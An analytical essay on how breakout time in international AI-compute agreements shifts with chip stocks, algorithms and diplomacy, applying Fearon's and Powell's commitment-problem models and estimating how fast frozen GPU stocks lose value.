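# Shifting AI breakout times and the durability of AI agreements

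## What breakout time measures and why it does not stay fixed

In an international AI agreement, states promise to limit how they develop or use artificial intelligence. The most ambitious proposals would cap training, the computing-heavy process in which a model learns from data. Training is the target because the strongest models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. A cap protects its members only if cheating takes long enough for the others to notice and respond.

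In an AI agreement, breakout time is how long a party that starts violating the deal would need to reach the capability the deal is meant to prevent. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

Whether that is long enough depends on how quick the other parties are. Detection time is how long after a violation begins they learn of it. Response time is how long they need, once they know, to take a step that undoes the violator's gain, such as forcing the offending data centre to shut down. Subtract both from breakout time and what remains is the breakout margin:

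breakout margin = breakout time − detection time − response time

If the margin is negative, a violation succeeds before anyone can respond. The response window equals breakout time minus response time. Inspectors have that long after a violation begins to discover it in time for a response.

Suppose a party would need 12 months to break out, and its rivals would need 4 months to detect the violation and 3 more to respond. The margin is 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 months. The response window is 12 − 3 = 9 months, so a tip-off in month eight would still come in time. Now suppose that a few years into the agreement, the party's breakout time has fallen to 6 months and nothing else has changed. The margin is now 6 − 4 − 3 = −1 month. The response window has shrunk to 3 months, so rivals who need 4 months to detect the violation would find it a month too late.

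| Months after the violation begins | Breakout time of 12 months | Breakout time of 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Response window closes |
| 4 | Other parties find out | Other parties find out |
| 6 | | Violator reaches the capability |
| 7 | Response takes effect, 5 months early | Response takes effect, 1 month late |
| 9 | Response window closes | |
| 12 | Violator would have reached the capability | |

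An agreement can move from the first column to the second, and stop working, even if every party complies fully and inspectors remain as effective as they were at signing. With these detection and response times, the threshold is a breakout time of 7 months. Faster inspections could restore some margin (finding violations in 2 months would bring it to plus 1 month), but the parties would first have to notice the problem and then agree to let each other's inspectors inspect more closely.

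Real cases will be much less clear than this. A nuclear bomb takes a known quantity of fissile material, but nobody knows what scale of training would produce a particularly dangerous AI model, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Two governments could look at the same chips and code and honestly disagree about whether a rival is three or nine months away from such a model.

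### What moves it

For a rough idea of where a breakout time comes from, ignore the preparations and suppose the violator only has to finish one big training run. Then:

breakout time ≈ operations the run needs ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Four things keep changing breakout time. Chips wear out, so breakout time grows if their owner does not replace them. Imports enlarge the stock of chips and shorten breakout time, for as long as the exporting government allows them. Domestic chip-making has the same effect, and foreign governments cannot stop it by refusing an export licence. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so breakout time falls even if the stock of chips stays the same.

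These forces affect some parties more than others. Suppose one country buys all its AI chips abroad and its rival makes its own. If exports stop, the buyer's breakout time lengthens as its chips age, while the rival's keeps getting shorter as its factories produce more. New algorithms help both countries, but the buyer gains less if it has few chips left to run them on. After a few years, the two countries will no longer be equals, even if the agreement they signed still treats them that way.

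A shift in breakout times can cause trouble before it happens, because the parties can see it coming. In the example, suppose both parties start with a breakout time of 12 months, and both expect that in three years one (the rising party) will be down to 6 months while the other (the declining party) stays at 12. Today each can catch the other in time, but in three years the rising party will be able to cheat and get away with it. It can promise now not to cheat, and may well mean it, but by then nothing will force it to keep that promise. So the declining party has a reason to leave the agreement now, or to race, while its position is still good, even though both might have been better off with a deal that lasted.

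Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal would benefit both sides, but it fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. The side that expects to become weaker doubts the other's promises because it expects them to last only while it is strong enough to enforce them. Not every shift in power wrecks a deal, and bargaining theorists have a formal condition for when one does.

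### Two detailed proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would hold off superintelligence until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The limit is strict enough to prohibit a repeat of the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. To enforce the limit, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory onwards and check what their owners do with them. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep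 a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, and the parties could change the thresholds after signing.

That research ban matters because better algorithms would shorten a secret training run. Suppose each H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 16, the most anyone could keep outside monitored sites, then performs 8 × 10^15 operations a second. It would take about four years to complete a secret run of 10^24 operations, in breach of the rule that anything above 10^22 needs approval. If algorithmic improvements cut the operations needed for the same model to a tenth, the same 16 chips would finish in under five months, and inspectors would have months rather than years to find the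 run. Scher and colleagues also expect models trained with 10^24 operations to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time any agreement takes effect. They judged in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that further advances could weaken it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its own scheme, Plan A, in July 2026. It takes the form of a year-by-year scenario in which America makes only good choices and everyone else, China included, follows their own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the plan, sets out the core of it. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, establish where all the existing ones are, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect.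 Companies go on training models there under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise in step from the early 2030s. From roughly 2035 to 2040 they hold the ceiling at the level of the most gifted humans, and use those AIs to work out how to make stronger ones safe. (Semafor described the pause as lasting "a couple of years", which is a good deal shorter.)

Plan A contains an explicit breakout estimate, though not under that name. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If one of them hid the other 1.5% and trained the most dangerous military AI it could, the group calculates that this government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the figure is right, that is a comfortable margin compared with the 12-month example, but it will shrink. Astral Codex Ten points out that AIs that take city-sized data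 centres to train today may one day take only academic-grade hardware, and then anybody could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A is therefore designed to achieve its aims for the deal within a decade or two, a schedule that depends on how fast the response window shrinks.

The two schemes also differ in what AI a party would have if it left. Under the draft from Scher and colleagues, a party that left after ten years would have roughly the models it started with, plus whatever algorithmic progress had occurred despite the research ban. A party that left Plan A in 2036 would have genius-level AIs to help it build superintelligence, so its breakout time would probably be much shorter, even if the auditors knew the location of every chip.

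### Where US-China diplomacy stands

Neither government has taken up either proposal, but the two have begun a dialogue on AI that grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism. Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that by the end of the visit the governments had agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

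The US and China agreed on no limits on chips or training. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an "incident". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Fortune and the Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the working-level contacts. An incident channel could help two governments respond to an accident, or to a rogue AI that worries them both. It would do little to shorten detection time under an arms-control agreement, because a cheating government has no reason to report itself.

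In November, the United States and China added a pledge about military AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

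The Chinese account is vaguer. In the Xinhua report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but the report does not mention a joint military pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported a session of the AI dialogue planned for November, so it is unclear whether that round took place.

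Even if both countries kept such a pledge, their breakout times would not change, because it governs what armies do with AI, not how much computing anyone has. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department unilaterally tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. The best chip China may buy under licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers were ordering few of those while they built up their own chip industry, which Bessent thought was "probably many years behind". If the controls work, they lengthen China's breakout time for now, but they also give China another reason to build the factories that would shorten it later.

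Trump and Xi parted without settling their dispute over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

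## Testing whether an expected shift in power will break a deal

A party that expects to weaken will accept worse terms later if leaving the agreement would be damaging enough. Political scientists have a formula for this threshold in the case of war, and anyone drafting an AI agreement can use it, though they will have to guess several of the inputs.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that because wars are expensive, there ought to be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why sensible governments might still miss it. They may misjudge each other, because each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has an incentive to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, which can lead a state to start a preventive war because it expects to be weaker in the future.

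In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state dispute something they can divide, such as territory. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a war gets its way from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ today and p₂ from the next period onwards. Once it is stronger it will demand more, up to the point where the declining state is only just willing to put up with it. The declining state can foresee this. The best offer it can hope for today is everything in dispute for one period, and it will turn even that down and attack if

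δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war. The discount factor, δ, is today's value of one unit of benefit received one period later. If δ is 0.95 and a period is a year, a dollar received next year is worth 95 cents today.

In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because of "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. It does so even though neither state is greedy or mistaken and it doesn't fear an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could push harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war, but everyone could see that nothing would hold a stronger Russia to the promise.

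### Powell's condition

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, turned this into a more general test. Two parties share a flow of benefits, modeled as a pie of size 1 that arrives every period. They can agree on how to divide today's pie but cannot commit to a division of later ones. Either party can fight instead. The winner takes every pie from then on, but fighting destroys a fraction d of each.

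The test needs a few more symbols:

- B is the value today of the whole flow, 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
- p is the rising party's chance of winning a fight today, and p + Δ is its chance from the next period onwards.
- M₁(t) is what the rising party can lock in, on average, by fighting in period t. Today that is p(1 − d)/(1 − δ).
- M₂(t) is the same for the declining party. Today that is (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

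Suppose the rising party wants to keep the peace and will pay whatever it takes. The declining party will accept nothing less than M₂(t), because it can get that much by fighting. The rising party can hand over the whole of today's pie, which is worth 1. It can also promise a share of later pies, but only up to a point. From the next period on it could lock in M₁(t+1) by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to live on less. That leaves at most B − M₁(t+1) for the declining party, which is worth δ[B − M₁(t+1)] today. The deal therefore fails if

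M₂(t) > 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]

Today's pie plus the discounted value of all later ones is the whole flow, so 1 + δB equals B. Substituting that, subtracting M₁(t) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much more the rising party will be able to lock in next period than it can now. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be shared minus what the two parties could get by fighting. If the shift is bigger than the surplus, the deal fails.

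Filling in the expressions for M₁ and M₂ and multiplying through by 1 − δ makes the test easier to use:

(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d

For very patient parties δ is close to 1, the starting chance p drops out, and the condition shrinks to

Δ(1 − d) > d

A draft that fails this test is unlikely to hold, because the calculation already assumes that the rising party concedes everything it credibly can. Passing is less conclusive, because it shows only that there are terms both parties would prefer to fighting, and the negotiators still have to find them.

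### A worked example

Suppose the rising party would win with probability 0.3 today and 0.6 from next year, and fighting destroys a fifth of everything. So p = 0.3, Δ = 0.3 and d = 0.2.

| | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole flow | 20 | 10 |
| Rising party can lock in today | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Rising party can lock in next year | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Declining party can lock in today | 11.2 | 5.6 |
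| Most the rising party can credibly offer | 10.88 | 5.68 |
| Shift, against bargaining surplus | 4.32 against 4 | 1.92 against 2 |
| Result | Deal fails | Deal holds |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the best credible offer falls short by 0.32, and the declining party fights. At 0.90, the offer is just enough. The threshold is about 0.917. For very patient parties, the break-even shift is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points, so an expected rise of 30 points would break the deal.

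Patience makes a deal harder to sustain when power is expected to shift. This is unusual, because people who care about the future usually have more reason to cooperate, since a quarrel today could spoil years of good relations. But here the declining party can fully count on only today's pie, because the rising party will divide all the later ones from a stronger position. The more patient the declining party is, the smaller today's pie is as a share of the total value, and the less it can make up for later losses. That share is a tenth at a discount factor of 0.90 and a twentieth at 0.95.

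The length of a period matters for the same reason. If governments can reconsider every month, the discount factor δ from one month to the next is very close to 1, even for a government that discounts heavily over a decade. When a sudden shift is coming, such as a new chip factory opening in March, the patient version of the test is safer because the declining party can wait until February to decide, when the shift is only a month away.

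Whether a deal holds also depends on how much the parties have to divide now. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell lets this amount vary from one period to the next. Fighting becomes more likely when the amount is small, because the rising party has less to offer the other side. Loans or foreign aid can help by giving the rising party more to offer.

### Slow shifts and hidden ones

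A shift in power can pass Powell's test every year and still break the deal. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay.

The reason is that small annual changes add up. Suppose that, in the same example, the rising party's chance of winning climbs from 0.3 to 0.6 in five annual steps of 0.06, and the parties are quite patient, with δ = 0.99. Over one year, the left side of the test is only about 0.05, far below the 0.2 that fighting destroys. Over five years, δ⁵ is 0.951 and the left side is 0.8 × (0.951 × 0.6 − 0.3) = 0.216, just above 0.2. The declining party would therefore do better to fight at once than to take the whole pie each year for five years and then face a much stronger rival.

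To see the effect of a delay, suppose δ is again 0.95 and the whole rise of 0.3 will arrive in four years. With four years to go, the left side is 0.151, so the deal holds. With two years to go, it is 0.193, and the deal still barely holds. With one year to go, it reaches 0.216, and the deal fails. Such an agreement could run for three years with full compliance and good relations, and then predictably collapse. Anyone judging a draft should run the test over every horizon they can forecast, and repeat it for each later year of the agreement.

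All this assumes that both parties can see the shift coming. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts in power that a state causes by investing in weapons, possibly in secret. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing. If the rival might miss it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

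A rough calculation shows how strong the suspicion has to be. It keeps p = 0.3, Δ = 0.3 and d = 0.2, and assumes that very patient parties split the bargaining surplus evenly. The declining party can expect 66% of the flow if its rival is honest, 42% if the rival has secretly armed, and 56% from fighting now. It does better by fighting if it puts the chance of secret arming above about 42%. If fighting destroyed only 5% of the flow, the threshold would drop to about 9%.

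Hidden shifts in power are a real worry with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a government can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres from satellite images, but it is far harder to tell which algorithms run inside them. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks this period of uncertainty is more dangerous than the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Kreps would rather have development go quickly and in the open, but Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed makes companies and states cut corners. For an agreement, better inspection is more useful than speed because it lowers suspicion without bringing anyone closer to AGI. However, inspection can backfire if inspectors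 find something alarming.

### Translating the test to an AI agreement

The parties to an AI agreement are deciding whether to stay in it, and war is only one of the alternatives.

| In the model | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Flow of benefits | What the parties gain from AI, trade and security while the deal lasts |
| Fighting | Leaving and racing, sabotaging a rival's data centres, or attacking them |
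| Winning | Reaching a decisive capability first |
| p | The rising party's chance of getting there first if the race began today |
| Δ | How much that chance will grow |
| d | The share of future benefits that the race, sabotage or attack would destroy |

The commitment problem could be unusually severe with superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50% that a country which built superintelligence alone would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other state could constrain it. Such a country could break any earlier promise. Its rivals might be happy for it to build superintelligence if it shared the technology and never used it against them, but they would have no way to enforce those terms.

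We can estimate p and Δ from breakout times. In the earlier example, both parties start out 12 months from the capability, and three years later one of them is only 6 months away. How much this improves that party's chance of finishing first depends on how much luck there is in AI research. If there is a lot, the time each party takes to finish is a bit like the time a radioactive atom takes to decay, with the breakout time as its average. A party's chance of finishing first is then its rival's breakout time divided by the sum of the two. For the rising party, that chance is 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5 at signing and 12 ÷ 18 = 0.67 three years later, so Δ is about 0.17. If there is hardly any luck, the party that needs 6 months beats the one that needs 12 almost every time, and Δ is nearer 0.5.

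Solving the patient version of the test for d gives the smallest loss that would keep the declining party in:

break-even d = Δ ÷ (1 + Δ)

That comes to 14% of all future benefits if luck plays a large part and 33% if it plays hardly any. Judged at signing, with the shift three years off and a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the figures fall to about 7% and 26%. The same two breakout times can therefore give a fairly sturdy deal or a fragile one, depending on how large a part luck plays, which nobody has measured.

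### Where the translation is weak

Leaving a treaty destroys much less than fighting a war. A country that withdraws may face sanctions, lose some trade and have to pay for an AI race, but it doesn't lose cities. If leaving destroys 5% of future benefits, the break-even shift for patient parties is only 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5 percentage points, which ordinary progress in chip-making might produce.

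The 5% may be too high, because many of the costs of leaving are temporary. War has a one-off cost in Fearon's formula, so as the parties become more patient (δ approaches 1), the right-hand side goes to zero and any expected shift in power is enough to cause a war. Powell noticed the same feature in a related model of Fearon's and preferred to assume that fighting destroys a share of the pie in every later period, which keeps it costly however patient the parties are. That assumption is more plausible for a war that ruins a country than for two years of sanctions, which a government planning for the next fifty years could sit out.

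The risk of catastrophe, by contrast, makes a deal more likely to hold. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that would make a race for superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. A state would have to avoid a great-power war, keep control of what it built, and then stop the people who controlled it from taking over at home. If a race might destroy the prize for everyone, d should include that risk. Suppose leaving the deal destroys 5% of the prize, and the race that follows has a 20% chance of destroying the rest. Then d is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24, the break-even shift rises to 0.32, and the deal in the worked example holds. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the break-even shift is 0.17 and the deal fails.

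For the deal to hold, both governments have to believe that a race is dangerous. If the declining party thinks a race would be safe while the rising party puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the declining party expects 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% of the flow from racing. The rising party can credibly leave it no more than 1 − 0.6 × 0.76 = 54.4%, so the deal fails. The deal also fails if their beliefs are swapped. The declining party then expects only 53.2% from racing, but the rising party will later be able to insist on so much that just 43% is left. Shared scientific work on the risks could therefore do as much for an agreement's durability as a change in the chip limits.

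The winner of an AI race also might not take everything. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its forces and disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, even a country with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. If only a fifth of the total benefits depend on who wins the race, a shift of 0.3 in the chance of winning moves only 0.06 of the flow of benefits. Leaving the deal is then not worthwhile for a country that would lose more than about 6% of that flow by doing so.

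Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that leaders will act on what they believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. So even a drafter who agrees with Fearon should run the test with the declining government's estimates.

It may be possible to change those beliefs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concludes that the United States would find it hard to promise credibly not to abuse a decisive advantage if its rivals were already confident that it would gain one and abuse it. If they were unsure, which the paper considers more realistic, evidence of restraint might reassure them enough to hold off. In the model, this evidence would lower the share that the rival expects the rising party to take. A small reduction could be enough in a close case like the worked example, where the best offer fell short by only 0.32 out of 20.

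A harder problem is that leaving an agreement does not fix the odds of winning at their current level. In Powell's model, a fight settles the matter at today's odds, but an AI race might take years, and the rising party's factories would keep making chips throughout. A declining party that left too early could find itself in the same race it had feared, with worse relations and no inspectors. Leaving makes sense only if the declining party can win before the shift arrives or can stop it, for instance by sabotaging those factories. So p has to come from a forecast of the whole race, which will often make early exit look worse than the simple formula does.

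Finally, nobody knows the payoffs. No government can say what share of its future depends on AI, or what a race would cost. The test works best backwards. Estimate the shift from forecasts of chips and algorithms, work out the d at which the deal would break, and ask whether leaving would plausibly cost the declining party more than that. If the answer is yes by a wide margin, the unknowns matter less. If the break-even figure is 20% and reasonable people put the cost anywhere from 3% to 60%, the draft needs terms that make the shift smaller. (Some terms can make it bigger, since a concession such as extra chips is itself a source of power.)

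### Other ways a deal can break

A party can also gain an advantage by moving first. Suppose a party's chance of winning is higher by f if it strikes first and lower by f if its rival does. Powell shows that waiting then works like a shift in power, because it gives the rival a chance to strike first. For very patient parties, the deal fails if 2f(1 − d) > d.

In an AI agreement, the first mover's head start is the detection time. Suppose two parties are equal and will stay equal, with breakout times of 12 months each, a detection time of 4 months and research that depends heavily on luck. If the other party can only respond by joining the race once it finds out, a secret violator finishes first with probability 0.64 instead of 0.5. So f is 0.14, and the deal fails unless breaking it destroys at least 22% of future benefits. Halving the detection time to 2 months would lower that threshold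 to about 13%.

Powell also describes a deal that fails because of its running costs. A state that can deter an attack indefinitely may still decide that paying for deterrence forever is worse than trying once to remove the threat. President Eisenhower considered this in a 1953 letter to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried that the indefinite cost of staying ready to retaliate would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship, and wondered whether the country might have a duty to start the war at the best moment. An AI agreement would impose a similar but smaller cost if it required every party to keep a large, idle reserve of chips in case another one cheated.

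Governments also contain factions with their own interests. In another of Powell's models, a faction in power starts a war that is bad for its country because winning would improve its chances of staying in office. Its domestic rivals would gladly compensate it for keeping the peace, but they can't commit to doing so either. A leader who could win an election by denouncing an AI agreement might leave it even if the country as a whole passed the test comfortably.

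### Why preventive wars are rare

Power shifts between states all the time, usually without war. Randall Schweller's 1992 survey of the record, *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that leaders of declining authoritarian states had preferred preventive war, but that no democracy had ever started one. Declining democracies accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. If that pattern is reliable, the model leaves out an important factor, the declining state's form of government.

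The claim about democracies depends on what counts as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War*, which explains Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as one, also includes China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, made before Egypt could absorb a large new supply of arms. Debs and Monteiro treat the American invasion of Iraq as preventive, and it came eleven years after Schweller's article. Counting only full-scale wars may also be too strict. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that even a limited shift in power can weaken a state's bargaining position and provoke a limited strike. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be sabotage of a data centre, which might never appear in a list of wars.

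The model implies that preventive wars should be uncommon. If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, very patient parties will fight only over an expected swing of more than 25 percentage points, and swings that large are rare between large countries. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since its defenders can always explain a peaceful shift by saying that war would have been too destructive. In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) gives a more specific explanation, based on twelve shifts among the great powers between 1860 and 1945. Lee argues that war was likely when the declining state had a strategy of fast manoeuvre, and that the shift passed peacefully when it could expect only a slow war of attrition. This fits the formula well, since a state that expects a quick victory also expects a low d, but twelve cases is a small sample.

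Powell, too, calls the importance of shifting power as a cause of conflict "an open question". In the later chapter, Powell admits that the required shift looks suspiciously large, because a state that expects to lose power can usually offset part of the loss by spending more on weapons. The best statistical support comes from American state politics, not from war. Parties that expected to lose control of a state legislature were more likely to adopt rules that made their policies hard to undo.

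Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory cannot explain how wars end. If a state fights because it can't trust its rival's promises, a ceasefire should be worthless unless one side has been eliminated. Yet 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 stopped short of total military victory. In their own model, war requires both a large, rapid shift in power and that neither side can credibly threaten to fight on for long enough to deter a surprise attack. The war can end once the fighting has destroyed so much that little is left to gain by continuing. We therefore can't confidently predict that a draft which fails Powell's test will collapse, but such a draft isn't safe either, since a large expected shift is still one of the conditions for war. Fearon similarly argues that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders much readier to risk a war in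 1914, but probably would not have caused one by itself.

There are further reasons for doubt in the case of AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine America or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Even a worried government might not know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack", and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify one.

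The point about science fiction is somewhat weaker now that the United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about the dangers of AI. The other two are good reasons to expect few wars over data centres, but much weaker reasons to expect an AI agreement to last, because a declining party can withdraw without attacking anyone or having proof of what its rival is doing.

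## Estimating how a frozen chip stock loses value

To run the test, a drafter has to forecast how each side's breakout time will change. The chips the parties already own are a good place to start. An agreement could freeze these stocks by having each party declare its AI chips and promise not to enlarge the total. A stricter version would also ban replacing chips that break. Stocks are usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so that inspectors can add up different kinds of chips.

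A frozen stock can lose value because chips fail, because they cost more to run than their output is worth, or because newer chips elsewhere outperform them. People often combine all three into a single estimate of a chip's "life", which is partly why estimates range from three years to nine. The differences matter a great deal for breakout time. A failed chip does no more work. High running costs matter to a company, but much less to a government determined to break out. A chip that newer ones outperform still does as many operations per second as when it was new.

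### Chips that fail

Some of the best public figures on how often GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) need replacing come from Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) report that Delta's operators had to replace four of 448 A100s, Nvidia's flagship from 2020, in 895 days, and two of 608 H100s, the next generation, in 146 days. The annual replacement rates were therefore 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. At the higher rate, about 960,000 of a million chips would remain after five years.

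These are small samples. Two failures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, and a chip that trains models around the clock may not last as long.

Some sources give much higher failure rates, but these mostly count interruptions to training jobs rather than chips lost for good. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces a widely quoted figure of 9% a year to Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, where faulty GPUs or their memory stopped the job 220 times in 54 days. That annualises to about 9 stoppages per 100 chips, but many of the chips worked again after a restart. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware cleared 22.7% of all failures, according to *Leto* (2026), which also cites a study of 256 GPUs where restarts could clear 73%. Stoppages also waste little capacity. A recurring Meta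 job on about 32,000 GPUs was interrupted 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers but still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026).

Older machines have longer records. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses cleaned data on 19,319 GPUs from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had at least one serious failure, which is roughly 4% a year over about six years. Most of the failures were uncorrectable memory errors, which affected 16% of Titan's GPUs. On Summit, the machine that replaced Titan, only 0.4% of 27,756 GPUs had such an error in five and a half years of heavy use, according to Zeoli. So a failure rate measured on one generation of chips may be badly wrong for another.

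A cluster also needs ordinary processors, network cards and other parts, which also break. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017. In a year of continuous operation, it lost one GPU, two network cards and five ordinary processors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, with many of the faults needing repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently disabled a server, IBM would have 78% of its servers left after a year at the lower rate and 54% at the higher one.

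How fast a frozen stock shrinks depends mainly on whether its owner can get repairs. With a good supply of parts, the loss may be under 1% a year. Without one, a loss of 10% a year is plausible, and it could be far higher. Nobody has published data on a large AI cluster that went years without repairs.

### Chips that cost too much to run

A chip that works perfectly can still not be worth the electricity it uses. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), explains that a data centre has a limited power supply and that newer chips do more work per watt. Once the efficiency gap is wide enough, the owner earns more by discarding the old chips and using their power to run new ones.

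*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt rose by 34% a year in AI supercomputers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview updated in November 2026, gives a gain of roughly 40% a year for leading chips, but it also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29%. At 34% a year, a five-year-old chip uses about 4.3 times as much electricity per operation as a new one.

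Even so, cloud companies keep their chips for a long time. Google's cloud shut down its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip came out by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that Nvidia's finance chief said GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. These companies all benefit when investors believe that chips last, and the fact that some six-year-old chips are still busy doesn't show how many from the same batch have died. But rental prices also suggest that old chips are worth keeping. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to keep running, only $0.05 of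 it for power, and rents for $1.02 to $1.58.

A freeze further weakens the case for retiring old chips, because the owner has no better ones to use instead. The cost of running them would also hardly restrain a government that had decided to break out. At Zeoli's figure, electricity for a million A100s costs about $440 million a year, which is small compared with what a successful breakout would be worth to that government. An estimate of breakout time should usually count old chips in full.

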